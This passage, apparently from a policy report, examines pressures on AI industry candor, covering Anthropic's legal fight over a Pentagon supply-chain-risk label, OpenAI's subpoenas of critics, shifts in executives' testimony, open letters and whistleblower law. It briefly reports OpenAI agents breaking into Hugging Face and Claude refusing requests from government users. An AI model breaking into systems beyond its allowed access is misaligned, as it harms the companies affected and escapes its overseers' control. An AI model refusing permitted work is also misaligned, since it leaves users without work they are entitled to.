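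Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had argued that speech connected with a contract negotiation is not protected. She disagreed, because Amodei was discussing the proper limits on military AI, a subject of public concern. The government did not contest the second requirement. For the third, she relied on what officials had written, including the posts and Michael's complaint about the press.

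The government said Anthropic would have received the same punishment if it had refused quietly. Lin noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude, and that nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. She found it hard to believe that Michael feared sabotage from a company he was still negotiating with. His main fear was also unfounded, since Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government dropped that argument and said the company might secretly corrupt a future version.

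Some of the evidence favours the government more than Lin allowed. Trump's post complained about a contractual matter, that Anthropic wanted the military to obey its terms of service. Two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth had threatened to apply the label if Anthropic did not accept the contract terms, which suggests that the company could have avoided it by accepting them. But the threat does not show that a quiet refusal would have brought the same penalty, because Amodei's essay and interview had already appeared when Hegseth made it.

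### Choosing a supplier

The government's main legal argument was that it had acted as a customer. Courts give the government more freedom when it manages its own workers and suppliers than when it regulates the public. In the leading case, an Illinois school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for criticising it in a letter to a newspaper. Pickering won in 1968, but the Supreme Court said judges must weigh a public employee's right to speak against the government's interest in running its services well. Later rulings extended this approach to contractors.

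Lin discussed the argument with a Justice Department lawyer at a hearing on 30 July. According to Lawfare's notes, the lawyer said that the government had acted as a contractor, and Lin replied that officials had presented the measures as a warning to others. She also asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

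Lin agreed that the department could stop buying Claude whenever it liked, but ruled that it had exceeded a customer's powers by ordering private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes a similar view in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (2026). He argues that Trump and Hegseth could have simply ended the contract, and that their posts gave Anthropic its best evidence.

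The legal scholar Michael Dorf argues in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) that a company that refuses to help with something it considers wrong is not necessarily speaking, so punishing the refusal does not automatically violate the First Amendment. But he thinks officials came close to admitting in their posts that they also disliked what the company said.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank with close ties to Trump, defends the department on other grounds. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict an essential technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a good reason for an army to avoid a supplier that sets conditions, but a much weaker reason to bar that supplier from selling to a housing agency.

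### A second law and a second court

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws at once. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) explain in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that Lin had only one designation before her. Challenges to the other go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | 2018 supply chain law (section 4713) |
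|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sensitive military computer systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: court blocks the measures | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the label |
| Decision | 27 August: unlawful reprisal | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In April the D.C. Circuit decided that having judges manage military purchases during a war would be worse than the financial harm to one company, but it agreed to hear the case quickly.

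Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Katsas reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that there was a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a current military operation. He found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

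The two judges interpreted some of the same events differently. In one incident, Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Lin noted that Amodei had told the department before the label was applied that the company had no objection. Katsas thought such concerns gave the department enough reason to exclude the product.

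Judge Karen Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Unlike a saboteur, who hides what a product will do, Anthropic had told its customer in advance what it would not allow. If the government can apply the supply chain risk label after such a disclosure, other suppliers may say less about their products' limits.

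On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would grant it, because they had reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, since 27 April. Lee and colleagues think that her August judgment has probably superseded it, which would require the government to file a new appeal within 60 days. The August judgment remained in force after the D.C. Circuit's decision.

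Anthropic has therefore won against one label but still carries the other. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could make them a risk. A company lawyer who reads both rulings can't promise an executive that publicly criticizing the Pentagon during a contract dispute is safe. A cautious lawyer would advise waiting until the contract is signed, when the public can no longer influence it.

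### The employees' brief

Soon after Anthropic sued, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google (38 according to Lin's August order) filed a brief supporting the company. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among them. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that the label "chills professional debate" about the benefits and risks of advanced AI.

Anyone the label had frightened into silence would not have signed, so the fact that the signers spoke out does not refute their claim.

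The signers were more credible than Anthropic's own staff would have been. They were defending a competitor, and OpenAI had just made a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had refused to make. They also took some risk, because their employers sell to the same government, but less than Anthropic's staff would have taken, and a chief scientist is harder to dismiss than a new engineer.

The brief is still weak evidence that anyone went quiet. The passages Lin quotes contain predictions of a chill but no names of people who have held back. The legal test did not require names because it depends on how a person of ordinary firmness would respond, and the government chose not to dispute the point. The court therefore never had to examine whether AI researchers had stopped talking.

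Many AI company employees still signed the July petition to slow down AI development, so the label had not silenced the industry about the dangers of AI in general. But criticising the technology is different from criticising the Pentagon, and Lin had already blocked the measures by then. When the government noted in court that Anthropic "continues to speak freely", Lin replied that her injunction might be the reason.

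In the D.C. Circuit, 15 briefs supported Anthropic and one, from AFPI, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, but no other frontier AI company filed a brief in its own name. Trade associations spoke for the technology industry, which let their members object without any one of them standing out. Companies often work through associations for ordinary reasons, and Anthropic's rivals had little commercial motive to help it, but fear of becoming the next target could also explain their choice.

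### OpenAI's subpoenas

Private companies can also make it expensive to criticise them. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it. Subpoenas are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, and lawyers in American civil cases can usually send them to people outside the case without asking a judge first.

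OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that had worked on SB 53, California's law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI requested his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

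Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics, a reasonable question in a lawsuit against a billionaire. One subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. Kwon also said it was normal for a deputy to deliver a subpoena.

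The scope of the requests is harder to explain. To find out whether Musk funded Encode, OpenAI needed financial records and any messages with Musk or his staff. Calvin's messages to legislators about a state bill would have shown little about Musk but a lot about Encode's lobbying and which former employees were talking to it. OpenAI's lawyers may have asked for as much as possible, as lawyers often do. For a former employee deciding whether to speak to a nonprofit, the motive matters less than the chance that OpenAI will obtain a record of the conversation.

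Neither Encode nor the Midas Project became quieter. Encode refused to hand over its private messages, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to its objection. He spoke publicly about this after the governor had signed SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, which OpenAI denied. But Johnston said that insurers refused to cover his organisation because of the subpoena. A large charity can absorb legal bills and find another insurer, but a group with two or three employees may be unable to pay for both a lawyer and its next report.

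The episode also drew rare public criticism from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who led the company's work on its mission, wrote on X that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career." Achiam evidently thought that even mild criticism could hurt his career, although he held a senior position and OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement agreements more than a year earlier.

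### Money in elections

Silicon Valley investors and executives have also spent money against politicians who want AI rules. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million.

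That November Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress. Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The group argued that state laws like his would slow American innovation and help China.

Election spending is speech that voters can judge for themselves, and it isn't a reprisal against an expert the way a dismissal is. It affects candor indirectly. A legislator who watches a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and legislators who aren't writing a bill have less reason to invite experts to testify. In the professor's calculation, the spending lowers the value of speaking but doesn't change the penalty.

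The advertisements did little to inform voters about the disagreement. One attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the immigration authorities, but did not mention that its sponsors objected to his AI bill. Politicians knew why he was a target. Bores campaigned on the spending, presenting it as proof that the industry feared regulation. Some researchers in Kempner's study responded similarly, calling it a badge of honour to be listed. Neither response gives much evidence about colleagues who drew the opposite lesson in private.

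Supporters of regulation also give money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Employees can infer what their bosses want from donations by companies and their executives. An OpenAI researcher who supports the RAISE Act knows that the company's president has helped to fund a campaign against the act's sponsor. An Anthropic researcher who thinks the act is badly written knows that the company has funded supporters of AI safeguards.

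## What the same people said under different governments

Prominent people in AI have answered the same policy questions under both Biden and Trump, and some of their answers changed. A public position can change for at least four reasons. The speaker may fear a penalty, stand to gain or lose money, have changed their mind, or be wording the same view for a new audience. Only a change made out of fear is always self-censorship. An executive who stops calling for a rule because it would be expensive is not acting out of fear, but the public still hears less than the executive believes.

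### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman is the clearest case because he testified to the Senate under both governments. On 16 May 2023 he told a Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the witnesses which reforms they would make. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, independent audits, and a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could take a licence away. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were meant for future systems, and told Senator Jon Ossoff that abilities such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents might require one.

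At a Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the Republican chair, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). A licence that a company needs before it releases a model is a form of prior approval, so the two answers conflict unless Altman was objecting only to heavy-handed versions of it.

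In his 2023 opening remarks, he used the word "risks" four times and "safety" six times. In 2025 he used neither word and spoke about infrastructure, energy and his childhood in St. Louis.

The audience partly explains this. The 2023 hearing was about rules for AI, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties supported a new agency. The 2025 hearing was called "Winning the AI Race", and by then, Axios (2025) reported, the mood on Capitol Hill had shifted towards little or no regulation. Altman agreed with the senator questioning him both times, though witnesses were free to disagree. In 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM told an incredulous Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think AI needed its own agency.

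Fear explains less of Altman's answer. In 2025 Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed NIST to set AI standards. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said yes, as did the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He was less supportive of government involvement than the other three, who faced the same committee and the same US president. But OpenAI may have had more to lose, since it had announced Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House that January.

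Altman said he had changed his mind. He told Senator Brian Schatz that some policy was good but that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of rules going too far. That is a belief about regulators. By the reasoning he offered in 2023, his beliefs about the models should have made licences seem more urgent to him, because OpenAI had reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

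Commercial interest fits the timing best. In August 2024, while Biden was president and the election was undecided, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. It argued that the federal government should make such rules. In 2022, it had also privately urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, in a paper that TIME published a month after Altman's first testimony. Altman could say that he only ever wanted strict rules for future systems, but that would make his answer to Cruz harder to explain, because some of those systems had nearly arrived by 2025.

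According to thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, guessed that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". The record supports both parts of this guess better than it supports the idea that he was intimidated.

### Altman after the summer of 2026

Altman's tone changed again in July 2026, under the same president. On 29 July he told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace" AI as models became more capable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI helped word the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause its training.

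In September, Altman told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026) that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important. He criticised both "doomerism" used to gain power and "blind optimism" that ignores the risks. He said that after testifying in 2023 he had expected Congress to create a basic framework for advanced AI, and he blamed its failure to do so on the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating without slowing innovation. In the remarks Axios quoted, he did not mention telling Congress in 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous.

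An election can't explain this second change. A change of belief is a more plausible explanation than it was in 2025, because a specific, alarming event came just before the change. Altman also said on an investors' podcast that the world might have to slow AI down, and investors are not an obvious audience for that message.

The other explanations remain possible. Trump had signed his order on AI and cybersecurity in June, so officials had become more willing to listen. A slowdown that binds every company also hurts a leading company less than stopping alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials had already forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company in that position may prefer predictable rules. Altman had still not returned to his original proposal, since pacing tools and voluntary reviews do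 not involve a licence that an agency could revoke.

### What the companies asked for

Companies also make formal requests to government, and these are easier to compare than answers to a senator's question. In spring 2023 the Commerce Department asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. In early 2025 the Trump White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March.

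| Company | Position in 2023 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable future models | Voluntary partnership with the federal government, and relief from state AI laws |
| Microsoft | A new agency, with licences for the most capable models | No pre-approval by federal or state government; support for NIST standards |
| Google | Existing regulators, advised by NIST, and no "Department of AI" | Rules for each sector, and a federal law that overrides state ones |
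| Anthropic | Reports to government on large training runs, and more money for NIST | Government security testing of models, and tighter controls on chip exports |

Microsoft's positions come from the policy blueprint it published in May 2023 and from Smith's testimony beside Altman in 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft both stopped asking for licensing. Google never asked for it and already opposed a new agency when Biden was president, which counts against reading its 2025 submission as a surrender to Trump. Google and OpenAI were also responding to the hundreds of AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, so their requests may have changed partly because the problem had changed.

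Of the four companies, Anthropic changed its position least. The news summary *Anthropic Removes Biden-Era AI Safety Commitments Amid Policy Shift* reports that the company asked the White House for more government oversight weeks after Vance's speech in Paris. All four dealt with the same administration, so pressure from Washington did not force them into one position. But Anthropic's consistency does not prove its candor, because the company may gain from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet, as Sacks and other critics have complained.

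In early March 2025, in the same week as Anthropic's submission, the Midas Project noticed that the company had deleted from its website the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House in July 2023. These included sharing information about managing AI risks and doing research on bias. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them.

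If Clark was right, Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website but was still keeping them. Someone may have deleted them while tidying an old page, or to keep Biden's name off the site while the company sought the new government's goodwill. An internal message explaining the deletion would settle the question. Without one, the best evidence is the submission, since a company afraid of the word "safety" would have been unlikely to ask for more oversight that week.

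Amodei was later more careful about tone. In October 2025 Sacks criticised Anthropic's calls for regulation. Within days Amodei published a long post disputing "inaccurate claims" and stressing how far the company agreed with the administration (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official*, 2025). He seems to have fitted his wording to his audience, partly out of fear of a powerful official. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms four months later.

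### Researchers who kept their position

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, sat beside Altman in May 2023 and asked for a safety review before companies release a model to millions of people, like the review American regulators require for drugs. He also asked for an agency that could recall models after release. In 2026 he was still asking for outside scrutiny, this time of the government's secret testing framework. That November he signed a public statement against Anthropic.

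Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed a call in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He signed the warning about extinction that May and, in October 2025, a call to prohibit superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal signed all three. Both men warned under Biden that people could lose control of AI, and they continued to do so under Trump.

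Russell's record is more informative than Bengio's because Russell works at an American university that depends on federal money and Bengio does not. Neither has a model to sell, which rules out most commercial motives. Both are famous and secure, so their records are weak evidence of how a postdoctoral researcher on a visa would behave.

They are also easy to find because they kept talking. A fairer test would follow everyone who signed the May 2023 warning through 2025 and 2026, including those who went quiet. The list of signatories gives their names and employers.

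### Counting the signatures

Four joint warnings since 2023 show how willing company staff have been to sign. The counts are hard to compare because the signers endorsed different things.

| Date | What the signers endorsed | How many | Serving staff of frontier companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | More than 300 at launch | The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and other executives |
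| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000, including members of the public | 15 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of them leaders |
| July 2026 | Building the tools to slow AI development if necessary | 1,134 on 28 July | Nearly all |
| November 2026 | Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" | About 90 at launch, over 1,000 within a week | None among the launch names |

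CIO Dive gives the 2023 total, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists the executives. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six staff signers at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI.

The first two rows don't show that Trump's return frightened the industry. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed in 2023, and none of them signed in 2025. But the 2023 sentence committed them to nothing, while the 2025 statement called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

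Executives sign warnings that don't restrict their business, whoever is president. The March 2023 pause letter separates the effect of the government from the effect of what signers are asked to support, because it called for a real restriction while Biden was president. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it. Two months later, still under Biden, the heads of the three leading companies signed the one-sentence statement about extinction. The pattern repeated under Trump. In October 2025 hardly any company staff backed a ban, and nine months later more than a thousand backed a request for tools that nobody would have to use yet.

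That does not explain all of the increase in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list, shows that OpenAI went from four signers to 330 and Anthropic from six to 533. The petition's milder wording and the break-in at Hugging Face contributed to the increase. Signing was also less risky for employees because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too, and because OpenAI itself said that the world may at some point need to slow the pace, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

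Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Their chief executives shared the position they were endorsing, so fear of their employer's disapproval cannot be the whole reason. Some may have worried about a future employer, the government or online abuse, and others may dislike publicity. Organisers could find out why by asking anonymous signers to choose a reason from a short list.

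The November 2026 statement is a poor measure of fear among employees of frontier companies. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about while using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signers ranged from Nobel and Turing prize winners to Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development who writes as Beff Jezos. An Anthropic employee who signed would have been denouncing their employer just before it sold shares to the public, and an OpenAI employee would have been attacking a competitor for something OpenAI does too. Neither problem applied to Gretchen Krueger, a signer whom *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists as a former OpenAI researcher.

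### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about records that already exist or that researchers could collect.

| Explanation | Private statements from the same months | Timing of the change | Experts outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Blunter than the public ones | Follows elections, threats and punishments | Change little |
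| Commercial interest | Discuss what a rule would cost | Follows competition and new bills | Change if they sell in the same market |
| Changed belief | Match the public ones | Follows new evidence about AI | Change in the same way |
| Fitting the audience | Same belief in different words | Varies from one listener to the next | Change when they address American officials |

Private statements are the most useful evidence and the hardest to get, but the Pentagon dispute produced two examples. Amodei's emails to Emil Michael matched his public statements, while his leaked memo to staff was much harsher about the government. An executive can evidently be frank in public about a technical judgement but guarded about the people who will receive it.

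Timing is easier to check, but it is misleading when two things happen at about the same time. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is useful evidence because it came before the election. The events of mid-2026 are less useful because the White House changed its policy within a few weeks of AI systems starting to break into companies.

Comparisons with foreigners require experts whom Washington cannot easily pressure, and few of them work at the frontier of AI. Hassabis works in London but for an American company. Staff of the French company Mistral signed the July petition, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The most surprising name is Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, who signed the October 2025 call for a ban when no leader of the three big Western laboratories would. Trump cannot dismiss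 him, but his company was behind the leading laboratories and had less to lose from a halt.

Surveys can help show what experts believe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If company scientists hold that view as widely as other researchers, many who did not sign the July petition agree with its signers and are keeping quiet. Nobody knows how the same people would have answered in 2024.

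### The Congress of January 2027

The next test begins on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets. A witness may then speak to a Democratic-led committee and to Trump's Commerce Department in the same week. AI will hardly have changed in that time, so a change of belief could not explain different answers.

Senators could make the test much more precise by repeating Cruz's question without his adjective: should a company need government approval before releasing a model above a set level of capability? They could ask it in the written questions that committees routinely send witnesses after a hearing, and the answers would be dated and easy to compare with those from 2023 and 2025.

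A comparison group would help separate the effects of political change from those of events that alarm everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten executives and ten professors answer the question in December and again in March. The number who say yes rises from two to six among executives and from seven to eight among professors. If an incident in between worried both groups equally, it would account for about one of the executives' four new yeses. The other three would need another explanation, such as the new committee chairs. This correction is only rough, because twenty people are too few for firm conclusions and professors also care who is listening.

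Witnesses' answers would also differ by motive. Someone tailoring answers to the audience would give the committee a clear yes and the department a clear no. Someone afraid of both would be vague with both, like the professor with the federal grant. An executive guided by costs would support whichever rule hurt rivals most, whether speaking to Democrats or Republicans.

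## Legal protection for those who speak

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to dismiss someone for making. Most such laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, so AI company staff have fewer chances to make a protected disclosure than they might expect.

Suppose tests have convinced an engineer at a frontier AI company in San Francisco that a model due for release next month could break into a regional power grid's control systems and shut the grid down. The engineer's managers have seen the results and still plan to release the model, which no law forbids. The engineer could warn a regulator, a member of Congress or a newspaper, but first wants to know whether the company could legally fire an employee for doing so.

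Whether the law protects an AI engineer who speaks out depends on where the engineer works, what job they do and whom they tell. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has often protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, after a disaster. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act.

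### Existing federal law

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The engineer needs the same protection but is not a federal employee. Under the Act, a CAISI scientist with the same test results could take them to a superior or a newspaper, provided that they were unclassified and no statute barred their release.

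In December 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. The Interior Department suspended her within days and later dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in her favour, holding that judges applying the standard should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. She got her job back in 2011.

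The engineer's warning would be strong by that test, since it rests on measurements and the release is a month away. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade would be weaker. The harm would be extreme, but experts disagree about how likely it is and when it might happen.

The act does not cover some government scientists, including those at the National Security Agency, whose director now decides which models count as covered frontier models. Intelligence staff have a narrower route, through inspectors general and congressional committees. For scientists elsewhere in government, a 2012 amendment protects reports that an agency is censoring research, if the censorship endangers the public. If the Wall Street Journal was right that officials told CAISI to stop publishing, a scientist who thought the order endangered the public might have been protected in reporting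 it.

Enforcement of these protections depends on the administration in power. The Office of Special Counsel investigates reprisals against federal employees. President Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, and Dellinger dropped his legal challenge a month later.

Federal law offers the engineer two partial substitutes. One protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger related to their employer's contract. An engineer whose company sells the model to a federal agency might qualify, but a colleague working on the consumer version probably would not.

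The other is securities law, including Rule 21F-17, which the OpenAI whistleblowers invoked in 2024. It would help the engineer only if the company seemed to have misled investors, for example by telling them that the model had passed safety tests it had failed. If the engineer's information led to penalties above $1 million, the engineer could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

The chance of such a payment has fallen. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, reports that SEC awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year and that the agency has put less effort into enforcing the rule. But it also warns that the time limit for bringing fraud cases extends beyond the present administration. Political change can therefore help a whistleblower, because a company that punishes someone under a lenient regulator may have to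 answer to a stricter one later.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger and from making contracts that prevent such reports. The law has three conditions that the engineer could fail to meet.

California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers an employee who tests models for hacking ability, but not one who builds the billing system and happens to see the test results, and not an outside contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility, and the weakening of safeguards that critics had wanted, to late amendments.

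The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A long blackout in a large city could reach that level. But an engineer who expected a shorter blackout to kill 30 hospital patients would have no protection, although most people would want to hear about it.

Whether SB 53 covers a report also depends on how the harm would come about. Expert help to a human attacker is enough for biological and chemical weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The engineer's report therefore qualifies if the model would attack the grid by itself, but probably not if it would only make human hackers much better.

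The same employees can avoid these difficulties by reporting a breach of the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. If the company had promised to test for hacking ability before release and skipped the tests, the engineer could report the violation without having to show that anyone might die.

Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors every quarter. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee without the report.

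### New York and Illinois

If the engineer transferred to the company's New York office, most of these obstacles would disappear. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects any employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. Employees can report the danger to a supervisor, a government agency or a legislator, including a member of Congress. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, which this engineer has done. A court can order reinstatement and back pay, and punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

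New York's better-known AI law, the RAISE Act, adds little protection for staff. As first proposed, it barred retaliation against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Legislators dropped that section before passing the bill in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

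The act does create a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to the state, as the insurance publisher IRMI explains. Professors and outside testers, whom employment laws do not cover, can use it. But the incident must already have happened, so the channel does not suit warnings about future risks. The act also does not let anyone sue a company for punishing a person who used the channel.

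On 17 September 2026, nine days after Coxon resigned, the New York attorney general urged AI company workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says they can do so anonymously through the state's whistleblower portal. Because the request covers unsafe practices as well as illegal ones, an engineer can respond to it even if no law was broken.

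Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that protect only reports of illegal acts. Illinois is another exception, because since January 2025 its general Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Its new AI law, SB 315, is mainly about audits and transparency. Engineers in both states get more protection from general employment law than from their state's AI law.

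### Europe

Now suppose that the engineer works in the company's Dublin office. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of EU law, so on its own it would fail the engineer in the same way as most American laws. But the EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public safety. A company that releases a model it knows could shut down a power grid, and does nothing about the risk, may well be breaking that duty, in which case the engineer would be reporting a breach of EU law.

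The directive covers a wide range of people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and colleagues who help with the report. If the company dismisses the engineer afterwards, it must prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects public disclosures, such as to a newspaper, if the authorities have not acted within three months (six in some cases), if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would probably bring reprisals or achieve nothing.

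In November 2025 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these companies, opened an encrypted online tool through which insiders can report anonymously and receive replies. The directive's protection against retaliation has applied to reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, so for the first eight months anonymity was the tool's main safeguard. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but European law would not stop an American employer from dismissing them.

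### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would help the engineer to different degrees, and none had become law by early December 2026.

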